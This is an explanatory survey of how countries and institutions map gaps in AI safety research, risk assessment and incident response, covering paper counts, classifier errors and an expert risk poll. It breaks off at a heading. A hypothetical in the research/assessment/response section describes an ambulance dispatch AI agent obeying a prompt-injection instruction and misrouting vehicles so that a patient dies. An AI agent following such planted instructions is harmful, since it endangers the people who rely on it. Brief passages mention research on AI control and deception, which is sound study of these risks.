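# Mapping gaps in AI safety research and risk response across countries and institutions

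## What these maps measure and who makes them

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) assessed 24 countries and found relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses in only six. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm; a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Such findings come from gap maps, which compare existing work or capacity with a stated standard and show where it falls short. Capacity means the people, money, powers, tools and procedures that enable a country or institution to do a task. Governments, universities and international bodies now publish gap maps of AI safety research, AI risk assessment and incident response. Most concentrate on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day and the systems built on them.

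"Six of 24" is shorthand for a longer statement, and a reader needs the longer one to know what the number is worth.

This survey uses the country as its unit. A survey could also use a single institution, such as a national testing body or a company, or a research subject, and the choice affects the results. For instance, the assessors counted state and provincial rules, so a country might do well because of one state's law even if its national government had none.

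To count among the six, a country needed an official channel for reports, a legal duty to report, and a public record since 2024 of officials receiving or handling a specific AI incident. Although the item's name mentions near misses, a country did not need rules covering them to qualify, so the figure does not show how many countries collect them.

The evidence consisted of public documents, such as laws and official notices, up to 31 August 2026. A "No" meant that the assessors had found nothing in the sources they listed, so a government that deals with its incidents quietly looks the same as one that ignores them. The assessors measured readiness, the degree to which the arrangements for a task can be shown to exist. They did not measure whether the arrangements work, which is harder to do.

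### Three standards for a gap

People use the word "gap" for at least three comparisons, and they do not always say which one they have made.

Under a peer standard, a country or institution has a gap if it has less than comparable ones. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 opinion piece by Lee and Hedlin, puts the yearly budget of the main US federal body for testing AI at $15 million and that of the UK's AI Security Institute at nearly $90 million. The US body has about a sixth of the money, although US developers released 59 notable models in a year and British developers released one. That looks like a gap, and the peer standard is attractive because it can identify one without anyone working out how much testing is enough. Its weakness is that it doesn't show whether even $90 million is adequate. If every country spends too little, the one that spends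 most still looks fine.

An expert standard defines a gap as less work than specialists call for. One way to set such a standard is to have specialists work on a draft together, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) did with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Another is to poll them, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did with 272 experts in 37 countries on 24 kinds of risk. Either method can identify needs that no country has met, which a peer comparison cannot do. But experts tend to say what needs work without saying how much, and the Singapore contributors did not all agree on how to rank their own list. A gap map based on a poll about the severity of risks also needs data on how much work each risk already gets.

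Finally, a legal standard defines a gap as any shortfall from what a law or commitment requires. This is the firmest of the comparisons when the text is precise, but it misses whatever the drafters left out. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined the reporting rules in the EU's AI Act and in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and found that in most cases both require reporting only after harm has occurred. It gives the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. By its account, SB 53's thresholds are more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, so a company could leave such a breach unreported and still comply with that law.

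Commitments are often too loose to serve as a standard. On 9 November 2026, governments and seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed independent assessments and better incident reporting at a meeting called by the French president. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French communiqué set no timetable or penalties. A surveyor can therefore record little more than who signed.

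The three standards can lead to different conclusions about the same case, such as the reporting of AI incidents to the US federal government. According to Lee and Hedlin, no federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and the White House accord in which companies pledge to find and fix safety problems adds no such duty. A company that does not report an incident therefore breaks no federal rule specific to reporting, so there is no gap by the legal standard.

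The federal government is typical when compared with its peers, since 18 of the 24 countries in the November assessment fell short of stable arrangements. The gap is clearer against expert recommendations, because Bengio and colleagues put shared incident reporting among the few directions in the Singapore Consensus that cut across every area of policy. Someone could therefore choose a standard that plays the problem down or up. The legal finding may also change if the unit assessed is a frontier developer in California instead of the federal government, because SB 53 does impose a duty there.

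### Research, assessment and response

AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, but each survey defines its scope differently. The Singapore Consensus covers technical work that makes AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful. It excludes policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. A survey that included policy papers would find a larger field with different gaps.

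Risk assessment means finding out what harm a system could cause and how likely and severe that harm would be. Developers and regulators use the results to decide whether a risk has crossed a threshold that calls for action, such as holding back a release.

Incident response means receiving reports of incidents, containing the harm, restoring systems and learning from what happened. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, a model's supplier might, for example, cut off a customer's access or go back to an earlier version it knows to be safe, while an organisation that uses the model might have to switch off the affected application.

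The Singapore Consensus lists both risk assessment and incident response as subjects for research, so the terms "research" and "response" can overlap confusingly. A country can publish many papers about incident response and still have nobody on duty when an incident happens. It may therefore rank near the top in a count of papers and near the bottom in a review of emergency arrangements.

An example helps distinguish the three. Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI agent, a system that plans and acts with little human supervision, to assign its vehicles. Somebody sends the service a message containing a hidden instruction. The agent follows it and sends half the fleet to the wrong side of the city, and a patient dies waiting for an ambulance.

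If the failure was one of safety research, nobody knew a dependable way to stop a model from obeying instructions buried in the text it reads, an attack called prompt injection. Even the most careful operator would have been caught out. If it was a failure of risk assessment, good defences existed, but the service had tested the agent only on ordinary calls and never on hostile ones, so it didn't know it needed them. A failure of incident response would show up both before and after the death. Another ambulance service had the same problem a month earlier but had nowhere to report it, and the dispatchers had no procedure for taking back control of the vehicles. Afterwards, nobody kept the logs, and the same thing happened in the next city.

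To a patient's family, it is the same event whether no test existed or the service failed to run one that did. The remedies differ, though, because a research grant would do nothing for a service that never ran the test. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which is a reason to be careful about treating every new harm as proof that research is lacking.

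### What outsiders can see

Map makers rarely observe capacity directly, so they rely on indicators, which are observable facts or numbers used as evidence for something broader. It matters whether an indicator measures inputs, activities, outputs or outcomes. Inputs are what goes into the work, such as money, staff or legal powers. Activities are the work itself, such as tests or exercises. Outputs are what the work produces, mostly papers and reports, and outcomes are the harm it prevents.

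| | An example from incident response | Can an outsider usually see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A budget and staff for an emergency team | Laws and public budgets, mostly; company spending, seldom |
| Activity | An exercise built around an AI failure | Only if the organisers announce it |
| Output | A published review of an incident | Yes, and it is easy to count |
| Outcome | Fewer people hurt the next time | Rarely |

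The World Internet Conference assessment had 130 yes-or-no indicators at its most detailed level. They include dedicated funding for safety research (an input), emergency exercises with AI scenarios (an activity) and official risk reports (an output). None measures harm avoided. The closest indicators are records that officials restored a system or checked that a correction had worked.

Most public surveys share that assessment's limitation. Harm that did not happen leaves no record, and measuring it would require estimating what would have happened otherwise. Most surveys therefore measure only outputs and leave readers to assume their effect on harm.

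The assumption is shaky. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points to evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response or corrective action. A country with a busy reporting channel may therefore be collecting reports and doing little with them. (Some responses will also have happened out of sight, so the true fraction could be higher.)

Companies sometimes hold the data needed to count a harm, or at least signs of it. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Nobody without access to the company's data could have produced that figure. It also doesn't show how many of those people ChatGPT had made worse, which an outcome measure would have to establish.

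*From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026), a paper about cybersecurity in the Global South, raises a related objection, that national capacity indices look at state institutions and not at what reaches households. Its argument extends to the newer indices for AI, because a government can take a greater part in global governance without protecting households any better. That seems right, and the objection also applies to the 24-country assessment, which looks for a law, a channel and a handled case, all things that a ministry has.

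### Who makes the maps

Academic groups classify risks, count papers and poll experts. Researchers at MIT, for example, merged 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into the list of 24 on which the 272 experts voted. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test AI models or research their risks, publish what they learn from testing. The UK's institute did this in December 2025 with a report on trends across more than 30 frontier systems. Intergovernmental bodies track whether their members are doing what they agreed to do. *Inside AI risk management*, on the OECD's AI policy site, describes the organisation's index of countries' progress on its AI recommendation, its monitor of AI incidents and its framework for companies to report on their practices. Campaign groups such as the Future of Life Institute grade the companies they are pressing to be more careful. Industry associations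 collect their members' promises. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, for example, organised a safety commitment that Chinese companies signed.

In practice these types overlap. The November assessment came from a committee of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, and its contributors include academics from Renmin University and Cambridge as well as staff of Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent. The steering committee and writing team of the Singapore Consensus included people from the Future of Life Institute and government officials from Singapore. Mixed authorship brings in knowledge that no single group has, but some contributors work for organisations whose field, budget or products the map describes. Readers therefore have reason to check contributors' affiliations before trusting a flattering or alarming result.

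### From Bletchley to the surveys of 2026

Most of this activity is recent. In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI and leaders asked for a shared body of evidence. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, frontier developers committed to safety assessments and to thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which gave outsiders some commitments to check. The first *International AI Safety Report*, written in response to the Bletchley request, came out in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. In April 2025 researchers met in Singapore to write the first version of the Consensus.

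*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. When this second edition appeared in February 2026, most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of the practices into law. National institutes were by then testing models together through an international network. In July 2026 a UN scientific panel released a preliminary report, and the updated Singapore Consensus gave societal resilience, including incident response, its own section. Its contributors explained that growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The 24-country assessment followed in November.

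The surveys have moved from describing risks towards checking the arrangements for managing them, partly because there are now more arrangements to check. It is less clear how binding these arrangements are. On 10 November 2026 AI100, a long-running study of AI's effects on society, published its first general report in five years. According to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса*, which relays the Japanese daily Yomiuri, the report faults the declarations made since Bletchley for having no legal force and no effect on norms. If that is fair, anyone mapping gaps between countries will have to rely on peers and experts for a standard for some time, because few jurisdictions have much law to measure against.

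## Counting safety research by country and subject

Peer comparisons of research usually begin with a count of papers, a method called bibliometrics. Papers are public and list their authors' addresses, and software can sort millions of them, so counting them takes less work than visiting laboratories. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts 11,829 articles on AI safety with a US author from 2019 to 2024 and 6,772 with a Chinese one. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), a survey of 40 countries by Beijing institutes that Yi Zeng directs, puts China slightly ahead, with 9,521 papers to 9,319 for the United States.

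Two counts of safety research can disagree and both be right on their own terms. Anyone who makes such a count has to choose a database, define safety research, sort the papers, credit each one to a country and decide which figure to publish. A different choice at any of these steps can change which country ranks first.

### Where to look and what to look for

ETO publishes its figures in the Research Almanac, a public dashboard. ETO's *Documentation* describes the underlying data as a merged collection of five sources, with over 280 million scholarly articles, including preprints. The same work often appears first as a preprint and later in a journal, so software has to match the two records. About half of the records across all subjects lack an abstract, which leaves the software with only a title to use.

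Zeng's team searched DBLP, a computer science bibliography that probably leaves out a good deal of work in law and medical journals. DBLP's records also have no abstracts, so Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, had to fetch them from three other services before sorting the papers they took from DBLP.

Other counts include only papers from leading conferences, which reject most submissions. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) uses 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Such counts show what reviewers accept, which may differ from what researchers in the field work on.

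The definition of safety research matters at least as much as the database. ETO deliberately defines it broadly, as research on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions "with minimal adverse side effects". This includes robustness, explanation of a system's decisions, bias, alignment with human values, and testing, but excludes most work on protecting privacy in machine learning. Papers on public policy are also less likely to qualify. Zeng's team, by contrast, has a category for governance and policy, and privacy is one of its two most prominent subjects. Silva and Oduro's definition is the narrowest, covering work on highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse and loss of control. They put discrimination in a separate class for ethics, and the robustness of narrow systems in another for reliability.

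Applied to four invented papers, the definitions give these results:

| Subject of the paper | ETO | *Global Index for AI Safety* | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a frontier model to human intentions | In | In | In |
| Gender bias in a hiring tool | In | In | Out |
| Images that fool a traffic-sign reader | In | In | Out |
| Training a model without exposing private data | Mostly out | In | Out |

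The best of these definitions depends on what the reader wants to know. ETO's would suit a health ministry that wants to know who could check a diagnostic tool, but most of the papers it counts would be irrelevant to someone worried about the most capable models.

### How sorting errors change a count

Keywords are the simplest way to sort papers, but they pick up unrelated papers, such as those that use "alignment" to mean matching words between a sentence and its translation, and miss safety papers with unusual vocabulary. Roytburg and Miller therefore first filtered papers by keyword, using 114 terms for safety and 102 for ethics, then had a language model check the remaining papers. These two steps reduced 102,329 papers to 6,442. Zeng's team combined keywords based on the first *International AI Safety Report* with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model.

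ETO trained a classifier, a program that learns to tell two groups apart. Its staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety research or not. They then wrote 83 rules of thumb, mostly based on words in the text, and trained a statistical model on the labels these rules produced. Silva and Oduro skipped the training and gave a language model written definitions along with each title and abstract.

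Recall and precision measure how well any of these methods works. Recall is the share of all safety papers that the method finds, and precision is the share of the papers it returns that are about safety. A method can do well on one and badly on the other, and precision falls most when safety papers are rare.

Suppose that 10,000 AI papers include 200 about safety. A classifier that finds 90% of those and wrongly accepts 2% of the other 9,800 will return 180 safety papers and 196 others, so 48% of the 376 papers it returns are about safety. It classifies about 98% of all papers correctly, but its count is nearly double the true number because there are far more papers on other subjects to misclassify.

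Someone who knows the error rates can undo the damage. Where *r* is recall and *f* is the share of other papers that the classifier wrongly accepts:

true number = (papers returned − *f* × all papers) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

In the example, (376 − 200) ÷ 0.88 recovers the true count of 200, but the correction depends on an accurate estimate of *f*. If a small test had put *f* at 1%, the formula would give 310 papers, and at 3% it would give 87. Researchers would have to check a large sample of papers that look like they should be rejected by hand to tell these rates apart, and people are tempted to skip this dull work.

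Errors of this kind don't cancel out when one compares years or countries. If only 50 of 10,000 papers were about safety in an earlier year, the same classifier would count 244. The true number would since have quadrupled to 200, but the classifier's count would have risen by only 54%, to 376. Similarly, if two countries each publish 200 safety papers, one out of 10,000 AI papers and the other out of 5,000, the classifier counts 376 for the first and 276 for the second, because the first has more non-safety papers that can be mislabelled. This could favour China or the United States over smaller countries in any count that relies on automatic sorting.

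ETO is unusually open about its classifier's errors, reporting a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% on its test articles. If those rates held for the whole collection, wrong acceptances would slightly outnumber misses and the total would be about 9% too high, which is tolerable. But they may not hold, because ETO drew some of the test articles from venues connected with safety, so safety papers were probably more common among them than in AI research at large. An earlier edition put safety at about 2% of all AI research, or 200 papers in every 10,000. If the classifier had wrongly accepted 1% of the other 9,800, about half of those 200 would be mistakes.

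People also disagree about which articles count as safety research. ETO had two researchers label the same 256 articles independently, and they agreed on 75%. This is a moderate result for specialists working from a written definition, since they would have agreed on about 50% if each had labeled a random half of the articles as safety research.

Classifying papers remains difficult even with language models. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a model score papers on how far they engaged with a neighbouring field, then scored a sample themselves. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement), was 0.48 on one scale and 0.38 on the other. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons convincing. The higher figures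 are hard to interpret as a test of the model because the model had influenced the people testing it.

### Which country gets the paper

Under full counting, each country with at least one author gets credit for a whole paper, so a paper with two authors in the United States, one in China and one in Britain counts three times. Under fractional counting, the countries split credit for one paper by their number of authors, so the United States gets half and China and Britain get a quarter each.

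| | United States | China | Britain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional counting, by author | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Fractional counting, by country | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Corresponding author only, if American | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac describes full counting, so its 11,829 articles for the United States include every article with at least one contributor at a US organisation. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, studies AI research as a whole and divides credit for each paper among its authors. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025), a review, credits each paper to the corresponding author's country, which is the rule in the last row of the table.

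The choice between full and fractional counting can reverse a ranking. Suppose a small country's researchers appear on 100 papers, each with one local author and three abroad, while a larger country's researchers write 60 papers without foreign coauthors. Full counting puts the small country ahead, 100 to 60, and fractional counting puts it behind, 25 to 60. Full counting is a fair measure of how many projects a country takes part in. Fractional counting is closer to measuring how much work its institutions could do if foreign partners withdrew, though it treats every author as having done an equal share.

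All of these rules assign authors to countries by employer. A Chinese citizen at the University of Texas counts for the United States, and an author with posts in both countries can count for either, depending on how the database recorded the affiliation. Hung treats such joint posts as a known weakness of fractional counting, and the other rules handle them no better.

Counts by organisation also depend on how papers are credited. A count published in 2026 of papers at three big machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) found Google DeepMind's name on 107 safety papers. When only the organisation presumed to have led each paper was credited, DeepMind had 42 and ranked third, behind a research fellowship and a Canadian institute.

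### Two counts on the same denominator

The Almanac puts China's share at 12%, and the Index puts it at 28.8%. For the United States, the shares are 21% and 28.1%. The figures differ largely because the two teams used different denominators.

ETO divides a country's articles by all safety articles in its collection, including those with no recorded country, which lowers every country's share. Zeng's team divides by the combined output of its 40 countries. The numbers in its chart add up to 33,105, and 9,521 is 28.8% of that. The team does not explain how it handled papers from several countries. If it used full counting, the denominator includes each joint paper more than once, and the percentages are shares of credits rather than papers.

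A rough way to make the two comparable is to add up the papers from the ten countries in the Almanac's main table, separately for each source, and recalculate each country's share of that total.

| | ETO, 2019–2024 | *Global Index for AI Safety*, up to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| US papers | 11,829 | 9,319 |
| Chinese papers | 6,772 | 9,521 |
| Indian papers | 2,327 | 784 |
| Published US share | 21% | 28.1% |
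| Published Chinese share | 12% | 28.8% |
| US share of the same ten countries | 37% | 34% |
| Chinese share of the same ten countries | 21% | 34% |

Compared this way, the two sources give nearly the same figure for the United States but still differ on China. Several things could explain the difference. One source counts privacy research and the other mostly excludes it, and China may do a lot of it. The Almanac covers six years, while the Index's count has no stated starting year. DBLP may also cover Chinese computer scientists relatively well, and a keyword search may catch more of their papers than ETO's classifier does. The published figures aren't enough to determine how much each of these contributes.

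Language may also affect the counts. The Almanac includes only articles with an English title or abstract, and ETO reports that it has lost access to many Chinese journals it once covered. It warns readers to take particular care with its figures for China. Including more papers in Chinese would presumably raise China's count, though by how much is unknown.

Neither source has the higher count for every country. India has three times as many papers in the Almanac as in the Index, and ETO finds that India's output grew by 1,481% between 2019 and 2024. The lower Index count may reflect which journals DBLP covers rather than neglect of safety in India.

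A recount could settle some of this. ETO publishes its safety labels for the works in OpenAlex, an open database of research, and ETO's *Documentation* for those labels says they come from the same classifiers as the Almanac's. Someone could count the labeled works fractionally, or add privacy papers, and see whether China's share changes.

Comparing a source with its own earlier figures is also risky. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, the first edition of its analysis, found about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, 40% of them with US authors. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* covered 2018 to 2023 and found about 45,000 articles, 30% of them with US authors. The current US share is 21%. Readers could easily misread these three percentages as evidence of American decline.

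The article counts don't fit that explanation. Thirty per cent of the earlier edition's 45,000 articles is about 13,500 US articles, but the current edition has 11,829. Moving the window forward by a year drops 2018 and adds 2024, and ETO's own data show US output growing by 66% from 2019 to 2024, so the total should have gone up. The fall must come largely from changes to the data. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that ETO dropped a commercial database, which removed about 7% of publications, and corrected many authors' affiliations, after which some countries' counts went down. China's share has stayed at 12% throughout, while its implied number of articles rose from about 3,600 to 6,772, an increase that reflects both real growth and revised data.

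ETO also cautions that its data for the latest two years may be substantially incomplete because databases take time to add new papers, so growth figures ending in either year are probably too low.

### Volume, share and citations

A country's number of safety papers is a poor measure of how much of its effort goes into safety, so Zeng's team also reports safety papers as a percentage of each country's AI papers. Singapore ranks first at 9.1%, followed by Saudi Arabia at 8.3% and the United Arab Emirates at 7.7%. Singapore has 745 safety papers, less than a tenth of China's number. Whether Singapore has a gap depends on whether the surveyor is looking for a minimum amount of expertise or a sensible balance between making AI stronger and making it safer. Percentages for small countries can also fluctuate, since one active research group may produce many of a country's safety papers.

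Citation counts are the usual proxy for research quality. In the Almanac, US articles average 48.1 citations, Chinese articles 35.5 and Indian articles 13. Australia has the highest average in this group, 50.9, with a tenth of the US output.

Most of the lead disappears when the countries are compared by the share of their articles that are "top-cited", ETO's label for the most-cited 10% of articles from each year. That share is 13.9% for the United States (1,643 articles) and 13.5% for China (916). A few very highly cited papers can pull up an average, and older papers have had longer to collect citations. China's output grew by 365% over the period, so more of its papers are recent. The top-cited measure corrects for the age difference by comparing papers only with others from the same year.

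This makes citations more useful, but they still measure attention. Researchers cite papers they build on, papers they think are wrong, and papers their subfield routinely cites in introductions.

### What the conferences accept

Conference counts avoid some of these problems, because the list of accepted papers is complete and public. In the count of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, a language model classified all 55,794 accepted papers from their titles and abstracts. It labelled nine of the 2,701 papers from 2019 (0.3%) as safety research, and 999 of the 11,979 from 2026 (8.3%). The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

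Silva and Oduro found similar results across ten conferences, with safety rising from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The three-conference count has 6.1% for 2025. Over the six years covered by both counts, safety made up about 3% of accepted papers in each. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but language models sorted the abstracts for both counts using similar definitions, and most of the papers come from the same conferences, so the counts could share the same mistakes.

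The 25-fold growth in share deserves less weight than the current level because the first year had only nine papers, so a few wrong labels could change the growth figure substantially. If the model had missed nine more papers that year, the true growth would be about 13-fold. That would still be steep, and a few wrong labels can't explain the rise from 101 papers in 2023 to 744 in 2025.

Safety makes up 8% of papers at these conferences but about 2% of AI research in ETO's earlier editions, even though ETO uses the broader definition. Much of the difference comes from the denominators. ETO divides by all AI articles, including many that apply standard methods in medicine, farming or finance. The conferences are where researchers present new methods, and safety has recently been popular there. ETO's 2% figure also covers research only up to 2023, before most of the growth at the conferences.

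The same data can show which subjects have few papers. In the three-conference count of 2,328 papers, interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is the largest subject, with 657. Training models to follow human intentions has 457. Control, keeping a model from doing damage even if it tries to, has nine, and AI biological risk has three. In the Index's list, alignment is the largest subject and the control of agents is the smallest.

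The low count for control is weaker evidence of serious neglect than it looks. The model had to put each paper under one of 17 subjects, so a paper that tested an AI system for deception and proposed a control method might have counted only under deception. Much of the work on control may also appear outside conferences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers to their own collection because recent safety work often comes out as preprints or blog posts. The count of three for biological risk probably also reflects researchers' reluctance to publish details that could help someone make a weapon. These small counts are a good reason to look for work published elsewhere before funding more.

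### Safety and ethics as separate camps

Bias and discrimination are the hardest topics to classify when deciding what counts as safety research. ETO includes them, while Silva and Oduro put them under ethics. The choice is partly a matter of taste, but it also follows a social division among researchers, which Roytburg and Miller tried to measure.

A study of 6,442 papers labelled each one by its keywords. A paper with only safety terms was pure safety, one with only ethics terms was pure ethics, and anything else was mixed. The study then built a network connecting authors who had written a paper together, keeping only people with at least two papers. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between people from the same group. Shuffling the labels at random among the authors, while leaving the network unchanged, gave a significantly lower figure. The separation is therefore unlikely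 to be due simply to some people having many co-authors.

The study's other results suggest a moderate divide between safety and ethics researchers. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the two groups, but the figure was still 86.4% with shuffled labels. Most research networks depend on a few busy people, and this one would do so even without a divide between the fields. By the study's keywords, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network had a mixed record, which is hard to reconcile with two closed groups. A chain of five collaborations connects only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs of authors, against 21.5% with shuffled labels, which is better evidence of distance between the groups.

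Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and found that 95.4% did not seriously engage with the other field. Three-quarters of the ethics papers never referred to safety research. Researchers in the two fields often worked on the same problems, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and systems that fail when the data change, but they used different words and methods.

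A gap map is supposed to show where work is missing, but a surveyor who defines safety research by its people or where they publish may report a gap that ethics researchers have already filled. Defining it by subject avoids this, but the surveyor then has to know the vocabularies of both safety and ethics. The definition also changes the size of the field. In Roytburg and Miller's collection, safety research amounts to 2,874 papers if only pure safety papers count, 3,483 if papers mixing safety and ethics are included, and 6,442 if ethics papers are included too.

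Silva and Oduro show what can be left out when safety research is separated from ethics research. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none makes it central. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Silva and Oduro argue that the narrow definition of safety determines whose injuries count as a catastrophe rather than mere bias, and that funders and companies then follow that definition.

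The result is partly due to the method. Silva and Oduro's model had to put every paper in exactly one class, and because the definition of ethics explicitly includes discrimination, it would nearly always have put papers centred on racial harm there. Another finding depends less on this classification, since it covers all 254 papers focused on race, whatever their class. Only three of them described racial harm in the language of safety, so researchers themselves seem to keep the subjects separate. Safety research therefore almost entirely omits race under Silva and Oduro's definition, but many of the missing papers would count as safety research under ETO's.

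### Research that no count can find

ETO acknowledges that it has no way of knowing how much research stays hidden. Companies and armed forces may never write their work up, or may write it up only for themselves. Its list of the ten companies with the most safety articles includes Robert Bosch, the German engineering group, with 93, and ends with Baidu at 76. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on it. It would be absurd to conclude that a maker of car parts and power tools does more than they do to keep frontier models safe. Bosch has reason to publish on the reliability of narrow systems, which ETO's broad definition includes, while a frontier developer may leave its most relevant results in internal documents. (Comparing companies' research needs other evidence, such as what they publish on their own sites.)

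Research missing from the databases may also distort comparisons between countries. Hung argues that AI researchers in the United States have moved from universities into company laboratories, whose output is less likely to reach OpenAlex, and that this helps explain the falling US share of AI publications. If the same is true of safety research, a count could show a decline even though companies were continuing the work without publishing it. For poorer countries, the problem is that some research appears in journals and languages that the large databases barely cover.

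The counts also don't measure whether research is used. A paper that leads a developer to change how it tests every new model may have a tenth of the citations of one that changes nothing outside universities. ETO's collection does record which articles patents cite, which suggests that an inventor found them useful. But safety methods can be useful without appearing in a patent, and a citation database doesn't record when a regulator borrows a test. ETO advises against using the Almanac alone to decide which country is ahead, and the same applies to the other counts. They are better at showing where published work exists than where knowledge is missing.

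## Finding neglected risks and research questions

Three conference papers on AI biological risk may be plenty or far too few, depending on how serious the risk is and how much research could reduce it. Surveyors can't learn either from the paper count or look it up elsewhere, so they ask experts.

### The steps of a Delphi survey

In a Delphi survey, a panel of experts answers the same questions over several rounds. Participants answer alone and give their reasons. Between rounds, the organisers send everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and participants may revise their answers. Someone who misread a definition can correct the mistake, and participants can disagree with a prominent expert without having to do so in a meeting. Some social pressure remains, since participants who see that most others gave a different answer may move towards it without having learned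 anything.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* polled 272 experts in 37 countries over three such rounds between September and November 2025. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran the poll and found panellists through their own database, nominations by colleagues, professional networks and a public form where people could volunteer. To qualify, a person needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The researchers could track responses only for the database and the nominations, where 163 of the 826 people invited completed the survey. Of the full panel, 214 finished all three rounds.

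Panellists received a list of 24 risks in seven domains, ranging from discrimination and privacy to economic effects and AI system failures. They said which risks they knew about and estimated the severity of only those. Each severity estimate therefore comes from only some of the 272 panellists. For example, lack of transparency had 163 self-declared experts, and environmental harm had 34.

For each risk, each panellist divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable disaster in one of eight other areas, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Panellists did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no further safeguards specific to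 AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

### What the panel estimated

On average, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. The table shows the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
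|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (such as deception or weapons design) | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (developers racing to release unsafe systems) | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Five risks stayed above 10% even with mitigations: dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; power centralisation; environmental harm (12%); and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

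These figures are averages, so a few very worried people can raise them a lot. If nine panellists put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the tenth puts it at 60%, the average is 10.5%, and the risk is included in the list of 18 even though nine in ten panellists placed it well below the cutoff. The panellists disagreed sharply about catastrophic outcomes, so it would be wrong to report that experts agree on the 18. The organisers formally tested for consensus on other questions, requiring at least 90% of answers to lie within one point of the median, but they did not apply this test to severity.

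Some risks are also too close to the 10% line to place with confidence. The 95% interval for false information, for example, runs from 8.9% to 18.1%. In a footnote, the organisers call 10% a descriptive reference level and warn that small changes to the definitions could push a risk across it. Their public summary, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, makes the stronger claim that most established risk management frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable.

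The organisers warn against combining the estimates as if the risks were independent. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But these risks overlap (an AI-designed bioweapon could belong under either of the first two rows), and the panel never estimated the combined chance.

The definition of catastrophe puts a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion on the same level, which, taken literally, equates one death with a $100,000 loss. A panellist thinking about money could therefore rate a much smaller harm as catastrophic than one thinking about lives. The organisers acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent. They originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after people testing the survey pointed out that it was too low. The change left a gap in the scale,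 so a $50 billion loss fits no level.

The bigger limitation for a gap map is that the panel rated how dangerous each risk is, not how neglected it is. The organisers didn't ask which safeguards work or how hard each risk would be to reduce. The steep fall for competitive dynamics, from 16.6% to 7%, may not mean that modest efforts would greatly reduce the risk, because a risk that starts high has more room to fall and each panellist may have imagined different measures.

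### How the Singapore Consensus reached its priorities

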